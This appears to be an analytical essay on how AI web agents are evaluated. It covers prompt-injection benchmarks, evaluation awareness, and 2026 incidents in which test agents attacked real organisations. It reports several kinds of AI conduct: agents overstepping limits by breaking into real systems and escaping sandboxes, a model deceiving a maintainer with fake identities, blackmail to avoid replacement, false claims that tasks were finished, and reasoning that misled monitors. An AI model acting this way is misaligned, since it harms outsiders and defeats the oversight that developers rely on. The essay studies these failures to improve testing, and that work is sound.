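The proxy can also simulate an attack. On REAL's 112 tasks, *WAREX* added a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to a different website. GPT-4o clicked the pop-up's button in 109 tasks, and in 88 tasks it reported only later that it couldn't do what the user had asked. One agent landed on the prank website and continued its shopping task there, typing "laptop" into the search bar. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may recover far more often from faults and attacks.

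An agent can't recover from a failure that it doesn't notice. In Emelyanov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness OpenManus declared all 152 tasks finished, but only 59.2% were finished according to the sites' logs. With another harness, OpenHands, the same model declared 63.8% finished, and 62.5% were finished according to the logs. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference between a 41-point gap and a 1-point gap is too large to be chance. The OpenManus agent would have had little reason to retry the tasks it failed.

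### Do learned procedures still work?

Some agents save procedures that worked, such as the steps for creating a project on GitLab, and reuse these "skills" in later tasks. Chen and colleagues tested whether skills remain useful when a website changes. They let agents learn skills on copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress, then gave them 355 tasks under different conditions. In some, the site had a new version or theme. In others, the researchers changed the layout and code of its pages or added pop-up windows that blocked clicks. Each task's goal, the functions needed to reach it and the test for success stayed the same.

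The success rates of one skill-learning method, called ASI, are typical:

| | Original site | New version or theme |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 53.7% | 41.8% |
| Altered layout and code | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Blocking pop-ups | 24.4% | 15.8% |

Pop-ups did the most damage to all four methods in the study. The table also shows that testing each change separately can be misleading. ASI lost 4.9 points from altered pages on the original site and 8.7 points on the new one, so the two changes together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. One of the other methods showed the same pattern and two showed the opposite, so evaluators can't assume a simple rule for combining the effects.

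Chen and colleagues present these drops as evidence that learned skills are fragile. But on the original site, ASI used only 0.18 skills per task on average, so at most 18% of the tasks involved a skill. Pop-ups lowered its success rate on that site by 29 points, so at least 11 of those points must come from tasks where the agent had not been using a skill. For those tasks, the pop-ups tested ordinary recovery. To measure how fragile the skills are, an evaluator would have to run the same agent with and without them under each condition.

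A further experiment shows that some of the failures came from how agents chose their actions. Chen and colleagues kept ASI's skills fixed and added a step that checks which of the agent's possible next actions the current page allows. The average success rate rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain was with pop-ups on the original site, from 26.7% to 33.2%. They were testing their own method, but better skills can't explain the gain because the skills didn't change.

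Models can also lose old skills when they learn new ones. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on one design of their sites and then on the oldest, the models got worse at the first design. Developers who retrain an agent after every redesign could cause the same problem if some of the sites it uses keep their old design.

### A fixed environment that the agent doesn't know

In all of the preceding tests, the agent knows its goal. ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games have fixed but secret rules, and the agent has to work out the goal as well as the rules, then use what it has learned on later levels. This tests learning within one game, and the evaluator can repeat the test exactly.

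The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring rewards fast learning. If a good first-time human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, so an agent can complete some levels and still score low. Later levels count for more.

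When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, a revision of ARC Prize's paper put the best score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report by Faisal (2026), lists scores for three newer models.

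| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the context window. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness.

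Astra could therefore work out nearly all the games, and its lower standard score probably reflects information it lost between steps. A claim about how well a model adapts is incomplete without a description of what the model could remember. The standard score is useful for comparing models, while the adapter score is useful to someone whose agent will have the same memory features. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory.

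OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a score of 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

Some harnesses would defeat the purpose of the test. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. The builders, not the agent, had adapted to the first game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report them along with the cost.

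### Keeping the changes secret

Whether something is novel depends on what the agent expects. A pop-up calendar is new to an agent that has only seen date fields, but a game with secret rules is no longer new to an agent whose developers have trained it on similar games. Evaluators who want to test adaptation therefore have to keep the test's changes secret from developers as well as from the agent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, required this in SAIL-ON, its programme on open-world novelty.

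ARC-AGI-3 only partly follows the rule. ARC Prize keeps many of the games private, but anyone can play the public ones and learn what kind of puzzle to expect. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

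Games also differ from ordinary work, even when they are kept secret. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic rules and a narrow format, and that they don't represent the real world's complexity. An agent that learns a game quickly may still not know what to do when a receptionist offers an appointment with a different dentist.

### What happens and what it costs

Controlled tests cover only the changes someone anticipated, though their designers often start from records of what has happened on real sites. *WAREX* chose its faults from studies of web failures published between 2005 and 2011. Chen and colleagues altered page code partly because software engineers had found that recorded test scripts usually break because page elements change or move, rather than because a function disappears. Ishmam and Marino copied designs from archived web pages. Websites and their faults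 have changed since some of these records were made, so the records wouldn't include a new defence against automated visitors, for example.

Live use can reveal problems that evaluators didn't anticipate. Before the App Store experiment, few would have thought to test whether an agent saves money while it waits ten days for a reply. But a single live run seldom shows why an agent behaved as it did. The agent may have started saving money because it noticed the cost, or because its growing notes had become hard to handle. An evaluator could find out by repeating the wait in a simulation, with the cost visible in some runs and hidden in others.

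Live use is also needed to find out how often each problem occurs. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $p_0$ of tasks without a fault and a share $p_1$ with one, and a share $q$ of real tasks involve the fault. Its success rate in use is

$$(1 - q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

With the *WAREX* figures for WebVoyager, $p_0$ is 42% and $p_1$ is 2%. If network errors affect 2% of real tasks, the overall success rate is 41.2%, and a developer may have more urgent things to fix. If they affect 20%, it is 34%. We can't learn from the controlled test which frequency is closer to the truth, because the evaluator decides how often the fault occurs.

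Monitoring live sites can supply the missing frequencies, but only for the kinds of change it records. Pan and colleagues, for example, counted expired tasks and changed routes, but did not measure how much each change would have hurt an agent that could look for another route. A fault's duration matters as well as its frequency. An agent that reloads the page after every error will do well if the fault is brief, as in WAREX, but if a clinic's site is down all day, the agent should stop and tell the patient to phone.

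## What does each kind of test reveal about safety?

When a clinic's website rejects a booking, a persistent agent looks for another way to get the appointment. That persistence usually helps in a test of ability, but it harms the clinic if the agent logs in with a password that a receptionist left in a public document. To judge safety, an evaluator needs to know which routes an agent will refuse to take.

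### Planting a hazard

In a closed test, the evaluator can include a hazard and count how often the agent falls for it. A common example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a product review. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents respond to prompt injection in simulations of a bank, a travel agency, an office and the messaging service Slack. For example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to somebody else.

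AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary tasks with a few dozen attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. After each run, one script checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attacker's success rate is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that can't make a bank transfer won't send money to an attacker either. If an agent obeys a share $o$ of the hidden instructions and manages to carry out a share $c$ of those it obeys, then

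$$\text{attack success rate} = o \times c$$

Suppose an old agent tries to follow 40% of attackers' instructions and completes half of those, so 20% of attacks succeed. A newer agent tries to follow only 25% but completes 90% of those, so 22.5% succeed. The newer agent looks less safe by attack success rate, although attackers fool it less often. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that this was because less capable models often fail to complete the attacker's instructions even when they try.

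An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches policies to tasks on business websites, for example that the agent must ask the user before it deletes a record. When Levy and colleagues counted policy violations as failures, the average success rate of three agents fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. The agents had therefore broken a policy in

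$$\frac{24.3 - 15.0}{24.3} \approx 38\%$$

of the tasks they completed. These agents are now old, so the figure says little about current ones.

Planted hazards harm nobody, and every agent faces the same ones. The evaluator can also repeat the test with a new defence, such as a rule that the user must confirm each payment. If fewer attacks succeed, the defence is the likely cause.

However, somebody has to think of a hazard before they can test for it. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its rules. It had seen milder forms of the behaviour, but its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything so severe.

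### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters more when testing safety than when testing ability, because a model that recognises a test can't gain a skill it lacks, but it may be able to avoid harmful actions until the test ends.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models handle a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. In one version, the model was also asked to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test.

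Lynch and colleagues didn't control what Claude Opus 4 believed in each run, so this difference doesn't establish that believing it is in a test makes the model behave well. They grouped the runs according to the model's own reasoning, and the groups may differ in other ways. In some runs, the model may think more carefully, and so both notice that the story is contrived and reject blackmail. It may also choose a plan first and then describe the scenario to suit that plan. Because every run was a test, the 55.1% isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real company.

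To measure how believing a scenario is fictional affects a model's behavior, an evaluator could add a clue that it is fictional to a random half of the runs. She would then compare all the runs with the clue to all those without it, whatever the model said about the scenario. But this would measure only the effect of the clue, which might not change the model's belief.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because harm seems not to matter if nothing is real. According to Mediasat, a group of hackers kept telling the coding agent Cursor that its malicious operations were only a simulation. An evaluator who doesn't know whether suspicion makes a model behave better or worse can't tell whether its safety score is too high or too low.

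### Imitations of the web

In November 2026, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described an attempt to make a closed test hard to recognise. Chrome engineers needed to test auto browse, a feature that lets an agent use websites on the user's behalf. They didn't want to use the live web, because it keeps changing and an agent could do damage there. But they couldn't just put imitation sites on their own domain, because an address like "fake-sandbox-sites" reveals that the site is a test.

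In the Mirror Dimension, when the agent visits a site's usual address, such as youtube.com, the test software intercepts the request and returns an imitation of the site. A browser would normally treat this as an attack, so the engineers set up the test browser to trust the imitations. AI agents build the imitation sites. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and others use the finished site and report faults.

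The engineers can plant prompt injections in a page's text, images or screen-reader labels at any step of a task. They first specified the attack in the page's address, but Mediasat reports that models often identified the test from the odd address, so the engineers moved this information to a part of the request outside the address. The system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as a person can write by hand. But variants from one generator may all overlook the same kind of attack, so they test less than the same number of independent ideas would.

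Removing the clues mentioned in models' outputs is a sensible start, but a model may also detect clues that its outputs don't mention. Evaluators could check for this by giving the agent the same harmless, read-only tasks on imitation sites and live sites and comparing its behavior.

*From the Wild Web to the Zoo* (2026) describes a simulated network of services, including email, online shops, shared work tools and identity management. The evaluator can inspect and reset the internal state of every service. Inspecting them all is useful because an agent can do harm in a different service from the one it is supposed to be using. Suppose an agent books the right appointment but also emails the patient's medical history to a stranger. A script that checks only the clinic's calendar would pass the run, but one that compares the state of every service before and after the run could find the email.

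### What people add

In AI Village, a project of AI Digest, several agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals together while the public watches. Kapoor and colleagues include it in their survey of open-world evaluations. Over about two weeks in 2025, Claude agents in the village sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors. That December, when the agents' goal was to perform acts of kindness, one sent an unsolicited thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious.

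No attacker had tricked these agents, and each email did little harm. A simulated inbox would have recorded the same 300 messages, but the evaluator would have needed to anticipate the problem and write a rule against it. In AI Village, the problem became known because real people received the emails and some objected.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord, and control of their own computers. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, and some of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, or took destructive actions on their computers. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of its computer showed that it had not.

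This arrangement produced problems that a fixed list of attacks might have missed, and most of the people exposed to them had chosen to take part. But we can't estimate how often such failures happen from 11 cases that researchers selected because they were interesting. The participants also knew far more about the weaknesses of language models than most people who will send an agent a message.

### Ten runs out of 122

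The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one of the few open-internet results that include a count of all runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with seven models. The agents' target was a simulated network, but AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

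Across 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, though it says some had limited effects.

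The share of runs with such an action is 8.2%. The usual formula for a standard error works poorly for small shares, and for a share of zero it gives an error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain. The Wilson interval is better. If $\hat p$ is the observed share in $n$ runs and $z$ is 1.96, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

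For 10 runs out of 122, it goes from about 4.5% to 14%. But this average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The upper limit for the five other models comes from the rule that an event with zero occurrences in $n$ independent runs could still have a true rate near $3/n$, which is about 7% for 44 runs. If AISI divided these runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with no events in nine runs could have a true rate as high as 28%. (This figure uses the exact bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/9}$, because the rule is less accurate for so few runs.) So we can't conclude that any of the five is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

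The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. One run may therefore have caused unsanctioned actions in others, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most were part of a single line of activity by Mythos 5.

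The 8.2% doesn't apply to ordinary use either. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had also never told the agents not to use the internet against real people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. He has a point about the set-up, but it doesn't make it obvious that an agent would invent several people to deceive a stranger. AISI says it did not expect actions this severe.

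The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured rate of a rare event. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. That is about one run in 23,500, roughly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate, although Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts to deceive people. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have offered an easy solution or never come near a real system.

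Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. An evaluator who finds no harmful event has to ask how likely the search was to find one. If the search detects only half of such events and finds none in $n$ runs, the true rate could still be near $6/n$.

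An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Few evaluators can do that many runs when each takes an agent many hours, so they make the harmful event more likely, for example by setting a task that has no honest solution. This can show that an agent is capable of a harmful act, but not how often it would commit one in ordinary use.

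### Sealed tests that reached the outside world

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In other incidents in 2026, the evaluators believed that their tests were sealed.

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a service that the test environments shared. They used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for help with their tasks. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

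Impossible tasks seem to have contributed here as well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some agents continued the attack even though they already had the correct answer. They had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version did not, so continuing the attack did not raise their scores.

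OpenAI had run the evaluations without the monitoring and other protections it uses for its public products. It later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In that test, ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions can reduce that rate more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do for its users, but a much better one to the risk of running a powerful model without those protections.

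An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was and let the evaluations resume. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate independently, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to 7–13 July. Their analysis therefore can't show how well OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

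Anthropic's incidents had a simpler technical cause. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a test environment built by the company Irregular was connected by mistake. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data from its systems. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

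OpenAI had a similar problem with a test environment from Irregular. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' incidents to one underlying issue. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about how often sealed tests leak than the same number of unrelated failures would be.

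A test isn't closed just because the evaluator intends it to be. Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have checked every path to the internet before the tests and monitored the runs as they happened. Evaluators can do both without knowing what the model believes or wants.

### What the models believed

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had treated real systems as part of an exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let them continue.

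Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to judge that a system was real.

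These experiments provide better causal evidence than the comparison by Lynch and colleagues, because Anthropic changed what the model saw instead of sorting runs by what it said. They suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation served more to justify its actions than to cause them. Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed.

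The experiments also made an earlier result less reassuring. The internal research model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic's July report cautiously described this as a sign of progress. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the continuations. The original outcome was unusual, and nobody could have known that from one transcript.

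Anthropic then built closed versions of the incidents to test more models. In one scenario, a model could solve the task only by breaking the rules, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models tested under the same conditions. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the gap of about 50 points is too large to be chance.

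The percentages are harder to interpret. Mythos 5's 82% rate in the closed test is about four times the 21% of its runs in which AISI found unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The closed test exaggerates the rate because its author designed it to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so we can't tell whether the model would have stopped in a real environment.

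The evidence from AISI's runs suggests that it might not have. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that Mythos 5 at first suspected that the entire internet was simulated. It later concluded that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably real, and continued the attack. AISI calls its evidence on this point mixed and says it can't determine when the agent understood what it was doing. Still, in the live runs, unlike in Anthropic's simulated ones, a model seems to have attempted serious harm after deciding that its surroundings were probably real.

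A closed test can still isolate a cause that is uncertain in live incidents. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the platform. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks' scoring, and that version attacked the platform in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewards for cheating during training contributed to its incident, though the imitation used much easier exploits and the two companies' models differ.

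Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor an agent. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because its reasoning also led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment reliably caught the attack.

Better imitations of the web might make this problem worse. If developers routinely show agents imitation sites at real addresses, a familiar address is no longer good evidence that a site is real, and an agent has more reason to treat a real site as fake. This is a reason to train agents to avoid serious harm whether or not they suspect a simulation, and for evaluators to state which systems an agent may touch. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this kind would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

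### Who may accept a risk for outsiders?

An evaluator can accept risks to her own computers. A clinic can agree to let an agent make test bookings, but it can't agree on behalf of a patient who loses a slot. In the 2026 incidents, the software maintainer, Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked had not agreed to any risk. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the attacks, so they had no chance to object or protect themselves.

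Some tests need to be realistic because a sealed test may hide what a model can do. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, points out that refusing to run dangerous tests would mean releasing models with less information about them. But it argues that this doesn't entitle evaluators to make outsiders take part. It proposes starting with simulated networks, then moving to monitored environments with approved destinations. Evaluators would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted targets and a person to approve any action that changes something.

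This seems right for tests of hacking, where a single mistake can affect thousands of people. It would be excessive for an agent that only reads a clinic's opening hours, although even that uses a little of the site's capacity. For cases in between, an evaluator can limit the harm in a particular task, as ClawBench does by blocking the final request. But that method wouldn't have stopped Kapoor and colleagues' agent from giving Apple an invented phone number, because submitting the form was part of the task.

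Asking for consent can spoil a test, because a software maintainer who knows an agent will try to deceive him this week will read every contribution with unusual care. Companies that hire people to break into their systems partly solve this problem by agreeing on the targets and limits in advance without telling every employee when the attempt will happen. A software project could make a similar agreement with an evaluator. As SC Media's commentary warns, though, such agreements depend on the test environment working as both sides believe it does, and in Irregular's case it didn't.

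It isn't always clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, because a developer supplies the model, an evaluator writes the task, and a contractor may build the environment. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular but said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. That commitment doesn't settle who is legally liable to a victim. SC Media's commentary recommends contracts that require evaluators to record each run's network access and notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment. Those contracts would protect customers, but outsiders harmed by a test have no contract with anyone involved.

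Kapoor and colleagues want developers to offer independent evaluators a legal safe harbour, so that evaluators can run necessary safety tests without breaching the developers' terms of service. This would help evaluators find problems that a company's own staff overlook. But a developer can waive only its own rules. GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's tests had violated GitHub's terms, which Anthropic could not have waived.

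The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents, according to Diario TI. AISI is a British government body that tests other organisations' models, so these duties may not have applied to its 122 runs. After the incident, AISI told GitHub and the users the agents had contacted, and helped to remove what the agents had left behind. It also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October it had introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and had resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

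Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of web material instead of the live internet. Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. These changes protect outsiders, but they also remove one way for the companies to learn how their agents treat people who aren't part of a test. The separation is also incomplete, because when OpenAI told its agents to break through the new barriers, some escaped from their virtual machines, and OpenAI had to repair the flaws they had used.

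Somebody also needs the authority to stop a test. Diario TI argues that this person shouldn't be the test's designer, since a designer who wants to measure a model's full ability has a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even that may be too slow, since Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. If those installations were evenly spread, a pause after 30 minutes would have come too late for about seven of them.

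## How have researchers tried to combine control with realism?

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of web material, partly to protect outsiders. Researchers have tested agents on similar stored copies, mainly so that they can repeat the tests. They have also generated realistic websites, used live tests to find failures that they then study separately, and used a few real runs to correct the results of many closed runs.

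### Freezing what a search can find

BrowseComp's questions require searching the live web, so scores depend on the search engine and on what is online that day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents.

BrowseComp-Plus includes documents that support each answer, along with misleading ones to make the search difficult. To find the supporting documents, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and its answer, and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the saved pages and looking for missing ones. To collect misleading documents, the researchers had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones, and saved the results of a Google search for each. The final benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

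With the documents fixed, an evaluator can change the retriever, the part of the search tool that chooses which documents to return, and keep everything else the same. BM25, an older retriever, matches the words in a query with those in the documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares their meanings. The table shows how often four models from 2025 answered correctly with each:

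| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from a better retriever alone. The retriever also affected the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 and 8.1 points behind with the other retriever, and both gaps are more than twice their standard errors. Two teams using different search engines on the live web could therefore disagree about which model is better at research and struggle to find out why.

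A fixed collection also lets researchers test an agent's ability to find documents separately from its ability to understand them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its failures in the ordinary test must therefore have come from not finding the right documents. Because the agent can't search the live web, it also can't look up answers posted there after the researchers saved the documents.

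The main weakness is that the researchers built the collection around the questions. They dropped 436 of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because o3 or the students couldn't find enough evidence or because the software couldn't save a page. Agents on the live web have to deal with these difficulties. Most of the misleading documents also came from searches about the test questions, so the collection contains little of the unrelated material that a real search engine has to exclude.

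Chen and colleagues tested whether the size of the collection mattered by adding millions of web documents, for a total of 9.8 million. They call this a tenfold increase, but it is nearly a hundredfold. They conclude that the larger collection doesn't change the ranking of retrievers or agents. However, they tested only two fairly weak agents this way, and the better retriever's advantage shrank considerably, from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B. An evaluator who used the small collection to decide whether a better retriever was worth its cost could greatly overestimate the benefit.

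In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled for training language models, without the test questions in mind. They kept a question only if the collection contained evidence for every part of it, and they edited some questions to fit. Their suite has 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, 43 of which they edited.

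On these 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with the search tool and 52.5% without it. Each score comes from a single run, but the score without search is high enough to show a problem that freezing the documents can't solve. The model could answer about half of the questions without looking anything up, probably because it had learned much of the material in training. If an evaluator reports only the 85%, readers may think that the agent found all of those answers by searching. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report both scores, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

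Zhu and colleagues point out that a score on a fixed collection doesn't measure robustness to changes in the web. An evaluator could measure that by running the same agent on several snapshots from different dates and on the live web. The snapshot tests would be repeatable, and comparing their results would show how much the agent's score depends on the date.

### Generating realistic websites

An agent can't book anything in a collection of documents. Yuan and colleagues' system, WebForge, builds complete websites in four stages, each carried out by an AI agent. In one example, a user wants to hold a wedding at Grand Estate Gardens on a Saturday in May, at one of the cheaper rates, while the white roses are in bloom.

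1. **Plan.** One model drafts the task and another revises it. The plan lists the site's pages, the steps of a solution and the correct answer. It also sets the difficulty on seven scales, such as how many pages the agent must visit and how much it must read from images. For the wedding, the agent has to compare a coloured price calendar with a chart of flowering times, and only 16 May meets all the conditions.
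2. **Generate.** A second agent looks at real websites of the same kind and builds a working imitation. It visited three wedding and venue sites for this task and built eight pages.
3. **Refine.** A third agent repairs faults and adds distractions. It created ten more pages so that links such as "Blog" led somewhere, and added a cookie banner and a pop-up that offers a private tour.
4. **Validate.** A fourth agent receives the solution and tries to carry it out in a browser. Here, the site misread the date and showed the wrong price, so the agent had to go back and correct it. It succeeded in 24 steps. If the agent can't finish a task within 50 steps, the system repairs or discards it.

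The system generated 1,260 tasks and kept 934. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that Yuan and colleagues tested, completed 75.9% of the tasks kept. It completed 86.4% of the easiest tasks and 58.0% of the hardest.

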